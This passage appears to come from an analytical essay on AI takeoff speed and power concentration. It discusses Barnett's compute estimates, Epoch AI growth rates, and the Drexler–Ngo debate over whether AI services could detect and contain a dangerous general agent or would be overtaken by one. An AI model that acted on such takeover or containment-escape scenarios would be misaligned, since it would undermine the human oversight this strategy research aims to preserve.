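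Barnett's lump makes a sudden lead easier to imagine, though the change may not be very sudden. He estimated that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much computing for training. Epoch AI's estimates imply that larger budgets and better methods together multiply effective computing about 14-fold a year. If that pace somehow continued and computing prices stayed constant, the change would take about four to nine years. Rivals could catch up more than once in that time, unless automated research shortened it.

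Drexler hoped that powerful services would be widespread before anyone built a dangerous general agent, so that people could use them to detect and contain it. Ngo thought that unified agents would eventually overtake any system of services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves. He doubted that governments would agree to stop people from building such agents. Drexler's hope is more plausible if several suppliers have similarly capable models and defenders can use models nearly as good as the best one. If one developer gains a long lead and keeps its best model to itself, Ngo's fear becomes more plausible.

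A decision-maker without rivals could also be human. Drexler worried less about AI systems seizing power than about how the organisations that controlled those systems would use their power. A government with a large enough military advantage could dominate others with many separate AI systems that each did only what officials asked. Dividing general AI into services would not prevent that, because the officials would coordinate them.
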